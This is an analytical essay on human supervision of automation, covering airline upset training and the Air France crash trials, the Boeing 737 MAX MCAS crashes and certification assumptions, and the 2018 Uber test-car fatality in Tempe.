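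European airlines had to introduce upset training from 2016. Since December 2019, new airline pilots in Europe have also had to take a course that includes at least three hours in a real aircraft. A simulator cannot reproduce sustained forces on the body, and a pilot who has felt them may be less startled the next time. But trainees still expect an upset during a lesson. Trainers can vary the timing and the fault, but they can hardly recreate an emergency that comes after several uneventful hours over the ocean at night.

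Regulators have been less strict about everyday flying. In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, and it issued fuller guidance in 2022, but neither document set a minimum amount of practice. Casner and colleagues give a reason to be careful about what counts as practice, since a pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows the flight director's bars still leaves much of the thinking to the computer.

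Several of the BEA's 41 recommendations concerned the aircraft rather than the pilots. It asked regulators to review how stall warnings behave at very low measured speeds and whether flight-director bars should reappear automatically. It also asked them to consider giving pilots a direct display of the angle of attack, which remains optional on most airliners. Within three months of the accident, European regulators ordered airlines to replace most probes of the type fitted to the lost aircraft. This made the original fault less likely but didn't help crews whose speed readings failed for another reason.

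### Seventeen years in the courts

French magistrates placed Airbus and Air France under investigation for involuntary manslaughter in 2011. Airbus was accused of underestimating the danger of iced probes and failing to warn airlines urgently enough, and Air France of failing to train and inform its crews properly. Magistrates dropped the case in 2019, but an appeal court revived it two years later. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies. It found that they had been negligent, but could not establish with certainty that their negligence had caused the crash.

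After a second trial in the autumn of 2025, the Paris appeal court reversed that decision on 21 May 2026 and found both companies guilty, Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. The fines are small for companies of that size, and the harm to their reputations may matter more.

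The court's wording goes further than the investigators' findings. The BEA, which does not assign blame, had listed the pilots' inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the causes, alongside the iced probes. A court can accept those findings and still hold the companies alone at fault if they left the pilots unprepared for a failure that had happened before. On that view, the copilot's mistakes were a foreseeable result of the companies' decisions. The earlier incidents partly support this, since other crews had also ignored stall warnings and skipped the procedure, but those crews did not pull their aircraft into a stall. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. According to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, Air France pointed out that earlier decisions had twice cleared it of criminal liability.

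## Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019: pilots as the assumed safeguard

Engineers who assess an aircraft's safety ask what each possible fault would do. The answer often depends on how quickly and how well the pilots react, so the engineers have to make assumptions about that. When Boeing assessed MCAS, a new function in the flight control software of its 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would notice a false command at once and correct it. Three crews are known to have received such commands on airline flights, and two of them lost control. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

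### What MCAS did

The MAX updates a 1960s design with larger engines, which Boeing mounted higher and further forward. In tests, the engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. This would have made the control column feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, which certification rules forbid. If the MAX had handled very differently from the previous 737, its pilots would also have needed simulator training.

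Boeing adjusted the aerodynamics and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, MCAS operated only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

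The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, a small vane that lines up with the airflow. MCAS used only one of them on any flight, so a single faulty vane could make the system push the nose down when the aircraft was nowhere near a stall.

MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move farther to have the same effect, and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees.

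Pilots learned none of this, because Boeing left MCAS out of their manuals and training. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX with a short computer course. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* of September 2020, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required simulator training. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, asked the FAA in 2016 to agree to the omission. The FAA specialists who set the training requirements knew only about the high-speed version of MCAS. Boeing had traditionally given pilots final authority over the aircraft, but it had not told MAX pilots about a function they would have to override if it malfunctioned.

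### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics on Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker and, once the flaps were in, MCAS. The captain kept trimming the nose back up. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the crew recognised that the stabilizer was moving by itself, and the captain used two switches to disconnect its electric motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew continued to Jakarta, trimming with a hand-turned wheel. Their logbook entry did not mention the stick shaker or the use of the switches.

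The next morning, the same aircraft took off as Flight 610 with a different crew. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the captain's speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for 10 seconds. Within two seconds, the captain pulled back on the column, then used his trim switches. The crew extended the flaps again, which should have kept MCAS off, but later retracted them.

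Over about the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up. The first officer spent much of this time finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed. He was also answering an air traffic controller, who gave the crew eight heading changes after they reported a flight control problem.

At 6:30:48 a.m. the captain asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much he had been trimming. MCAS then pushed the nose down for eight seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for one. In the last minute of the flight he trimmed nose-up for a total of about 10 seconds, while MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24. He was soon pulling with more than 90 pounds of force. He said the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was busy on the radio, told him it was okay. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

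### Ethiopian 302

In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and that they should switch off the stabilizer motor and leave it off. The order did not name MCAS, though Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that an unrepaired MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 followed the new instructions in time. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

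Ethiopia's accident investigators reconstructed the second crash, on 10 March 2019, in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022). The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, and the first officer was 25 and had 361. Just after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right showed about 15. The captain engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, but it disconnected after 32 seconds. The stabilizer was then at 4.6 units, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down.

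| Time (a.m.) | MCAS command | What the pilots did | Stabilizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:40:00 | Nose down for 9 seconds | Captain pulls with about 90 pounds of force, then trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 8:40:22 | Nose down for about 7 seconds | Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds, cutting the command short | 2.3 |
| 8:40:38 | None | Crew switch off the motor, as the first officer has suggested | 2.3 |
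| 8:40:43 | Nose down, with no effect | Captain asks the first officer to pull with him | 2.3 |
| About 8:43:11 | None | Crew switch the motor back on and briefly trim nose-up twice | 2.3 |
| 8:43:21 | Nose down for 5 seconds | Both pilots pull | 1.0 |

The crew used the right switches to cut power to the stabilizer motor within 40 seconds of the first MCAS command, but by then the stabilizer was well out of position and they could move it back only by hand. For two and a half minutes they pulled on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds. Certification rules allow 75 pounds for short periods and 10 for long ones. The first officer tried the hand-turned wheel that moves the stabilizer and said it was not working. With the engines still near take-off power, the aircraft was flying faster than its 340-knot limit. At such speeds, the air presses on the stabilizer so hard that the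 wheel can be very difficult to turn.

The crew probably switched the motor back on because they could not hold the nose up much longer, but this also allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer again. The recorders stopped 23 seconds after MCAS's last command, with the nose more than 40 degrees down. All 157 people on board died.

### What the safety assessment assumed

Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. They classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic" in their scheme, which meant less control or more work for the crew. The NTSB found four assumptions behind that classification: pilots would easily recognise a false command and could counter it by moving the controls in the usual way; doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength; they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column; and they would carry out the emergency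 steps they had memorised.

The classification mattered because it determined how much further analysis Boeing had to do. A major hazard may occur roughly once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it, which would have ruled out relying on one sensor. An invented calculation shows how much depended on the pilots. Suppose false activations occur at the maximum rate for a major hazard, and one crew in 100 fails to cope. The rate of crashes is then

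1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million flight hours,

or 100 times the limit for a catastrophe. To meet that limit, all but one crew in 10,000 would have to cope.

Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that a crew would respond within about three seconds. The Lion Air captain pulled on the column that fast but took much longer to use the trim switches, and Boeing had counted on both actions in its assessment. According to the House Transportation Committee, a test pilot in a 2012 Boeing simulator session took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't report this to the FAA.

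Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations. They decided that these were no worse than a single one, because the pilot would fully reverse each before the next began. But if a pilot reverses only three-quarters of each 2.5-degree movement, the remainders add up to 2.5 degrees after four activations. Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing had never simulated the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations, and concluded that its assumptions about crews "turned out to be incorrect", as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

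The NTSB focused on a different omission. To test pilots' reactions, Boeing had moved the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would, but had not simulated the faulty sensor. The test pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn, but had no stick shaker or warnings about speed and altitude. On the real flights, one bad sensor caused all of these at once. The warnings called for several checklists, and nothing in the cockpit showed the crew which to do first. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in a press release that there was a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX and what these crews had faced.

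The NTSB's argument holds even though three flights are a small sample, because its complaint was that Boeing had tested its assumption under conditions much easier than the fault would produce. It noted that in 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry had called for better ways to check such assumptions. In seven recommendations, it asked the FAA to make Boeing redo the assessment with all the alerts included, to require the same for other airliners, and to develop tested methods for predicting what pilots will do. It also wanted cockpit systems that show crews the most urgent action when several alerts go off together, a problem that an FAA team had described in 1996.

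### Leveson's control loops

Once the sensor had failed on the MAX, MCAS did what its designers had specified. The crashes therefore don't fit well with the chain of failures, each setting off the next, that accident reports often describe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, had been developing an alternative since the early 2000s called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she set out in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In this model, an accident happens because the people and machines that should have kept a system within safe limits did not, whether or not any part broke.

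An analyst using STAMP first names the limits. One for the MAX might be that automatic trim must never move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract. The analyst then draws the control loops that should enforce the limits. These resemble the thermostat's loop, but also include managers and regulators, who issue instructions and receive reports. For every command in the diagram, the analyst considers whether it could be missing, given when it should not be, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stopped too soon, or continued too long. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why someone might give an unsafe command, particularly a mistaken belief about the state of what they control.

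Both crashes fit this scheme well. MCAS gave nose-down commands when there was no danger of a stall. The Lion Air first officer stopped trimming too soon, and the Ethiopian crew switched off the trim motor before they had finished trimming. Neither crew had learned about MCAS in training, so they had little chance of working out what was moving the tail. They also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, because a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and put off the repair until a later update.

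Boeing's managers were supposed to make sure designs were safe, but they had also set the goal of avoiding simulator training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting, obtained by congressional investigators, recorded a worry that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and training. Staff agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing trim system. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design. Another engineer, Curtis Ewbank, complained after the second crash that managers had rejected a system for detecting false airspeed readings, partly because it might require more pilot training.

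The FAA oversaw Boeing largely through Boeing's own employees. US law lets the agency delegate certification work to a manufacturer's staff, who check designs as the FAA's representatives while the company pays them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. That year, 39% of the representatives who answered an internal Boeing survey reported undue pressure. The House Transportation Committee found that some representatives knew about the test pilot's 10-second response and did not tell the FAA.

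Delegation can be defended on practical grounds, because the FAA could not hire enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft, and the engineers who know a new system best usually work for the company that designed it. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and had contributed to aviation's safety record. But delegation works only if the regulator learns of problems, and with MCAS it did not. The FAA kept relying on an early description of MCAS after Boeing had made it four times as strong.

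STAMP is weak as an explanation because almost any accident can be called a failure of control. It also doesn't rank the failures it finds, so two analysts may stress different ones. It is more useful before an accident, because engineers using it have to consider harmful commands from equipment that is working as designed. Someone still has to act on the answer, though, as the 737 MAX shows, since Boeing's engineer asked the right question about the sensor three years before the first crash.

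### The case against the crews

Some experienced pilots and investigators thought the crews should have saved both aircraft. After the first crash, Fortune (2018) pointed out that the pilots had kept control for about 10 minutes and that another crew had landed the same aircraft with the same faults the night before. The Lion Air first officer did not know the steps he should have memorised for unreliable airspeed. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the Indonesian investigators' contributing factors included weaknesses in manual flying, checklist use and communication that had already appeared in the crew's training. The airline also returned the aircraft to service with a recurring fault.

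The Ethiopian investigators' findings caused an open dispute. They named only MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24, and the American and French agencies took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. The NTSB (2022) published its comments because Ethiopia had left them out of the final report. It accepted that MCAS was a cause but thought the investigators had paid too little attention to human performance, including the crew's failure to reduce thrust. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, similarly said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that investigators had not explored why the crew failed to act effectively.

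The criticisms of the crews are largely accurate, and leaving them out would deprive other airlines of useful lessons, but they don't justify Boeing's assessment. Even the crew that landed safely needed more than three minutes to identify the problem, with a third pilot in the cockpit. Chesley Sullenberger, who had landed the US Airways A320 on the Hudson in 2009, told Congress that he had tried the failure in a simulator and, even knowing what was coming, could see how a crew might run out of time. Airlines employ pilots of varying ability, some newly qualified, and a manufacturer that makes them the safeguard against a faulty sensor has to design for all of them.

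### Repairs and a new law

Regulators grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and the FAA let it return to service in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it limits how far it moves the stabilizer so that pilots can still hold the nose up with the column alone. The alert for disagreeing sensors now works on every MAX. Boeing had tried to avoid simulator training, but pilots must now practise MCAS and stabilizer failures in a simulator before they fly the aircraft.

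The software changes remove the particular fault, and the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, deals with some of its institutional causes. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate an aircraft's essential controls without a command from the crew. The FAA can still delegate certification work to company employees, but it must approve each of them individually. It may not delegate the approval of critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour.

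Another part of the act would have barred new airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX, still unapproved, would have missed the deadline. Boeing argued that pilots were safer with similar cockpits across the family, and Congress exempted both versions. In return, it required a further check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings, on existing MAX aircraft as well as new ones. The trade was reasonable, but the old alerting system that had worried the NTSB will stay in service for decades.

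The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began sharing that work with Boeing again, each issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

### The cases in court

The criminal case concerned what Boeing had told the FAA, not the design of MCAS. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and avoided trial through an agreement worth $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Forkner, the only person prosecuted, said Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

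In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal. In 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge, arguing that a jury might acquit the company, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026). Boeing, whose own employees had certified its aircraft, would pay or invest $1.1 billion and, as Fortune (2025) reported, choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

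O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", Insurance Journal (2026) reported. He said he had no power to block it merely because he disagreed. Victims' families appealed and lost on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately and that it had no authority to review the merits of the dismissal. On 26 May the court declined to rehear the case, according to Curley (2026).

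The appeal judges also wrote that pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS had caused the crashes. This explanation is narrower than any of the investigators' accounts. The Ethiopian crew had received the FAA's instructions and used the right switches, but still could not recover.

The families have had more success in civil courts. In August 2026, Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died on the Ethiopian flight, heard Boeing accept full responsibility for that crash in open court (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). That month, a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer killed in the crash (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

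## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: a paid monitor

Companies that develop automated driving systems pay test drivers to sit at the wheel on public roads and take over when the software makes a mistake. Unlike pilots and plant operators, who supervise finished machines that regulators have approved, these drivers supervise machines that their makers still expect to fail. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down until about a second before the impact.

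### 5.6 seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system, which detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system did all the driving, but only on routes that Uber had mapped. Uber's operators were on the loop, with instructions to watch the road, hold their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency.

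At 9:58 p.m. the car was heading north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the central median, where there was no crosswalk. The table below uses the car's data, as reported in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | System's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
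|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
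| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions, but it discarded those positions each time the classification changed. It then based its prediction on what objects of the new type usually do. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would probably travel along its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. The system therefore tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would keep walking across the road.

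Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained its operators to watch for these pedestrians before it gave its software the ability to do so.

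### Why the car did not brake hard

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and it could avoid her only by braking harder than Uber allowed. Uber had capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) and limited how quickly the braking could build up.

When a hazard called for more than that, the software held off braking for one second. Uber explained that the system sometimes raised false alarms, and that it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to them. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software braked up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber was relying on the operator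 to deal with such emergencies, so the software did not brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

False alarms are a reasonable argument for a short pause in an experimental system, but a weaker argument for what the system did after the pause, because by then the hazard had persisted for a full second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

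A rough calculation shows how much Uber's braking limits mattered. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the emergency began, and stopping in that distance would have taken a deceleration of about 0.85 g. Police found that the car could manage 0.92 g on that road, so it could barely have stopped in time if full braking had started instantly. Under Uber's limits, braking force built up so slowly that even braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast and removed the pause. With those changes, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s.

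### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

The car came out of a long curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the point where it hit Herzberg, who had just entered the lane to its left. Suppose that an attentive driver notices her there, is travelling at 45 mph (66 feet per second) and brakes at 0.92 g (29.6 feet per second squared). The braking distance is

66² ÷ (2 × 29.6) = 74 feet.

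Each second the driver takes to react adds another 66 feet.

| Reaction time | Total distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 173 feet | Stops 70 feet short of Herzberg |
| 2.5 seconds | 239 feet | Stops 4 feet short |
| 3 seconds | 272 feet | Hits her at about 28 mph |

With weaker braking, at 0.7 g, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds would still have stopped in time, but one who took 2.5 seconds would have hit her at about 20 mph.

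On these assumptions, the driver had about 2.6 seconds to start braking. The NTSB put it at 1.9 seconds, apparently by subtracting the time needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds available. That estimate is cautious, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one that keeps its speed. By either calculation, a driver who reacted within 1.5 seconds would have stopped in time.

It is less certain how soon a driver would have noticed her. Herzberg wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. In a police visibility test four nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew he was in a test. The car's video shows Herzberg only in the last two seconds before the crash, though investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much better lit than it looks in the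 video. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that some normal drivers would have hit her too. He may be right, but the distances support the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

When Vasquez looked up, she was about 60 feet from Herzberg, too close to stop in time. At the car's speed, full braking takes about 66 feet, even with no reaction time.

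### The safeguards Uber had removed

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, two people rode in each test car. One sat at the wheel, while the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's path and noting anything unusual. That autumn, Uber gave the operator a tablet that made taking notes easier, and stopped sending the second person. The company told investigators that this let it run more test cars. But the remaining operator now also had to look away from the road to take notes, and had no colleague who might spot a hazard or object to phone use.

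Uber also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its equipment working, using 20 slightly different versions of Herzberg's walk. The car missed her in 17, usually by slowing enough for her to get past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's own simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

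Uber solved the technical conflict within nine months of the crash by changing its radar frequencies and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. It could have done this before relying on one person to handle emergencies.

A camera inside the car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the phone ban. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

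The NTSB saw these decisions as signs of a poor safety culture. The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in the field. Uber required drug tests before hiring and after a crash, but Vasquez took neither. Investigators found no evidence that she was impaired, so the missing tests did not contribute to the crash, but they show that Uber applied its own rules loosely.

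Uber stopped all public-road testing the next day. It resumed in December 2018 with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had a separate safety department and had begun to set up a safety management system, a formal method that airlines already used to identify risks and check that the controls work.

### What watching does to people

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the previous lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its records show she had not touched it. According to the streaming company's records, her account had been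 playing a television show on her phone since 9:16 p.m., before the car left for the public road.

Psychologists have two explanations for why people stop watching machines properly. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. Research on it goes back to Norman Mackworth's wartime clock test and is the basis for Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching. The second is automation complacency, in which people check a machine too little because it usually works. Complacency can develop over weeks or months, and a rested person can be complacent from the first minute of a shift.

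Complacency fits Vasquez's behaviour better. The show was playing before the drive began, so the drive had not worn out her attention. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, which had given her little reason to think she needed to watch constantly.

Researchers have found complacency in several kinds of work, including air traffic control. The NTSB cites a 1993 experiment in which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found it in people monitoring several simulated industrial systems at once. The agency concludes from this research that people are less complacent when the task is simple, and that they are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails.

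As with airliners, better automation can still be safer overall. But as experimental cars improve, they pass through the middle range of reliability that Wiener and Curry suspected was the most dangerous. Operators of an early version must intervene often, which keeps them alert. As the software improves, they have less to do, and the company may see the smoother rides as a reason to cut staff. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, accused Uber's managers of doing this, and argued in a separate statement that complacency had affected them as well as Vasquez.

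### Breaks, alerts and a second person

After the crash, Uber limited operators to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a compulsory break after two. Previously, they could drive for four and a half hours before a break was required. Shorter spells are a sensible response to the vigilance decrement, but they would not have helped in Tempe, because Vasquez had been driving or supervising the car for only about 45 minutes.

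An alert might have helped. Uber later installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Vasquez's last look down began about six seconds before impact. A chime after three seconds would have given her about 1.7 seconds to look up, see Herzberg and start braking hard. A chime after two seconds would have given her about 2.7. A one-second difference in the delay could therefore decide the outcome, but too short a delay would annoy operators with a chime every time they checked the tablet.

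Such a system can also miss people who look away often but briefly. Vasquez looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and 16 of those glances lasted less than three seconds. In 2026 the NTSB recommended that cars sold to the public with partial automation warn drivers about repeated short glances as well as long ones. But the supervisor's report may matter more than the chime, because an operator who expects someone to see the video is less likely to start watching a television show.

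A second person can watch the road and discourage a colleague from using a phone. In Uber's earlier two-person arrangement, the passenger spent much of the time on a laptop, so the arrangement was better at discouraging phone use than at spotting hazards. After the crash, Uber explicitly made the passenger responsible for watching the road as a backup. Pennsylvania began asking for a second operator, or extra training for a single one, in tests above 25 mph. By late 2019, every company testing there used two operators.

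The NTSB said only that the second operator and the live monitoring began to address the failures of supervision. It did not measure how much either improved people's performance. Two bored people may come to rely on each other. In later comments on proposed rules for automated trucks, the NTSB still wrote of the "absolute necessity" of developing an effective countermeasure to complacency.

### Who caused the crash?

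The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency contributed to the crash, and it traced all three to the company's safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

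Arizona had required very little of Uber. The governor's 2015 order mainly required that someone inside or outside the vehicle be able to direct it if necessary. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber's cars always had an operator, so the company submitted nothing. The state accepted the operator as a safeguard without asking how Uber would keep her attentive. California, by contrast, required a permit, special training for operators and reports of crashes.

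Green objects that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own evidence. The agency had written that humans are very poor at monitoring automation, and that Vasquez's distraction was a typical effect of complacency. If so, he argues, the people who put her in that position were better able to prevent the death than she was. Uber had months and large resources to design a safer test, while Vasquez had a few seconds. He calls it nonsense to expect anyone to concentrate on a monotonous road for 73 laps.

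The agency's wording can be defended, partly on grounds Green gives himself. Investigators have traditionally used "probable cause" for the event closest to the accident and "contributing factors" for earlier ones, so the order doesn't necessarily reflect their importance. The NTSB's regulations also say that it does not assign fault or blame. And Vasquez did more than let her mind wander, since for much of the drive she broke a rule she knew, when her main duty was to watch the road.

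One of Green's weaker arguments is that a Level 3 car should have asked Vasquez to take over in good time. Uber had told its operators to watch constantly, which a Level 3 car does not require, and the NTSB describes the system as intended for Level 4.

He is right about the effect of the wording, though. Few people who read that an operator's failure was the probable cause will know about the convention, so the company's failures will look secondary. Uber had already caught 18 operators with phones. This is stronger evidence than the laboratory studies because it shows that the company knew its staff did this and still relied on one unsupervised person to brake in an emergency. Two months before the Tempe report, the same agency had criticised Boeing for assuming that pilots would respond promptly to a fault. The agency could have included Uber's similar assumption in the probable cause,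 alongside what Vasquez did, without excusing her.

### The criminal cases

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the conviction could become a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

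In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors therefore pursued only the operator, Vasquez, although the NTSB had also found failures by the company and the state. The outcome resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that Vasquez could have prevented the crash by doing the job she had agreed to do.

### What became of the recommendations

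The NTSB made six recommendations after the crash. The table gives their status in April 2026, from the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, and the closing dates, from the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

| Addressed to | What the NTSB asked for | Status |
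|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety report from every company testing on public roads | Open, response unacceptable |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the reports, including plans to keep operators attentive | Open, response unacceptable |
| Arizona | Require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for inattentive operators | Open, awaiting a response |
| Arizona | Have experts review the applications | Open, awaiting a response |
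| Association of state motor vehicle administrators | Tell other states about the crash and urge them to do the same | Closed in December 2020 |
| Uber | Finish its safety management system | Closed in April 2024, after another developer had acquired the unit |

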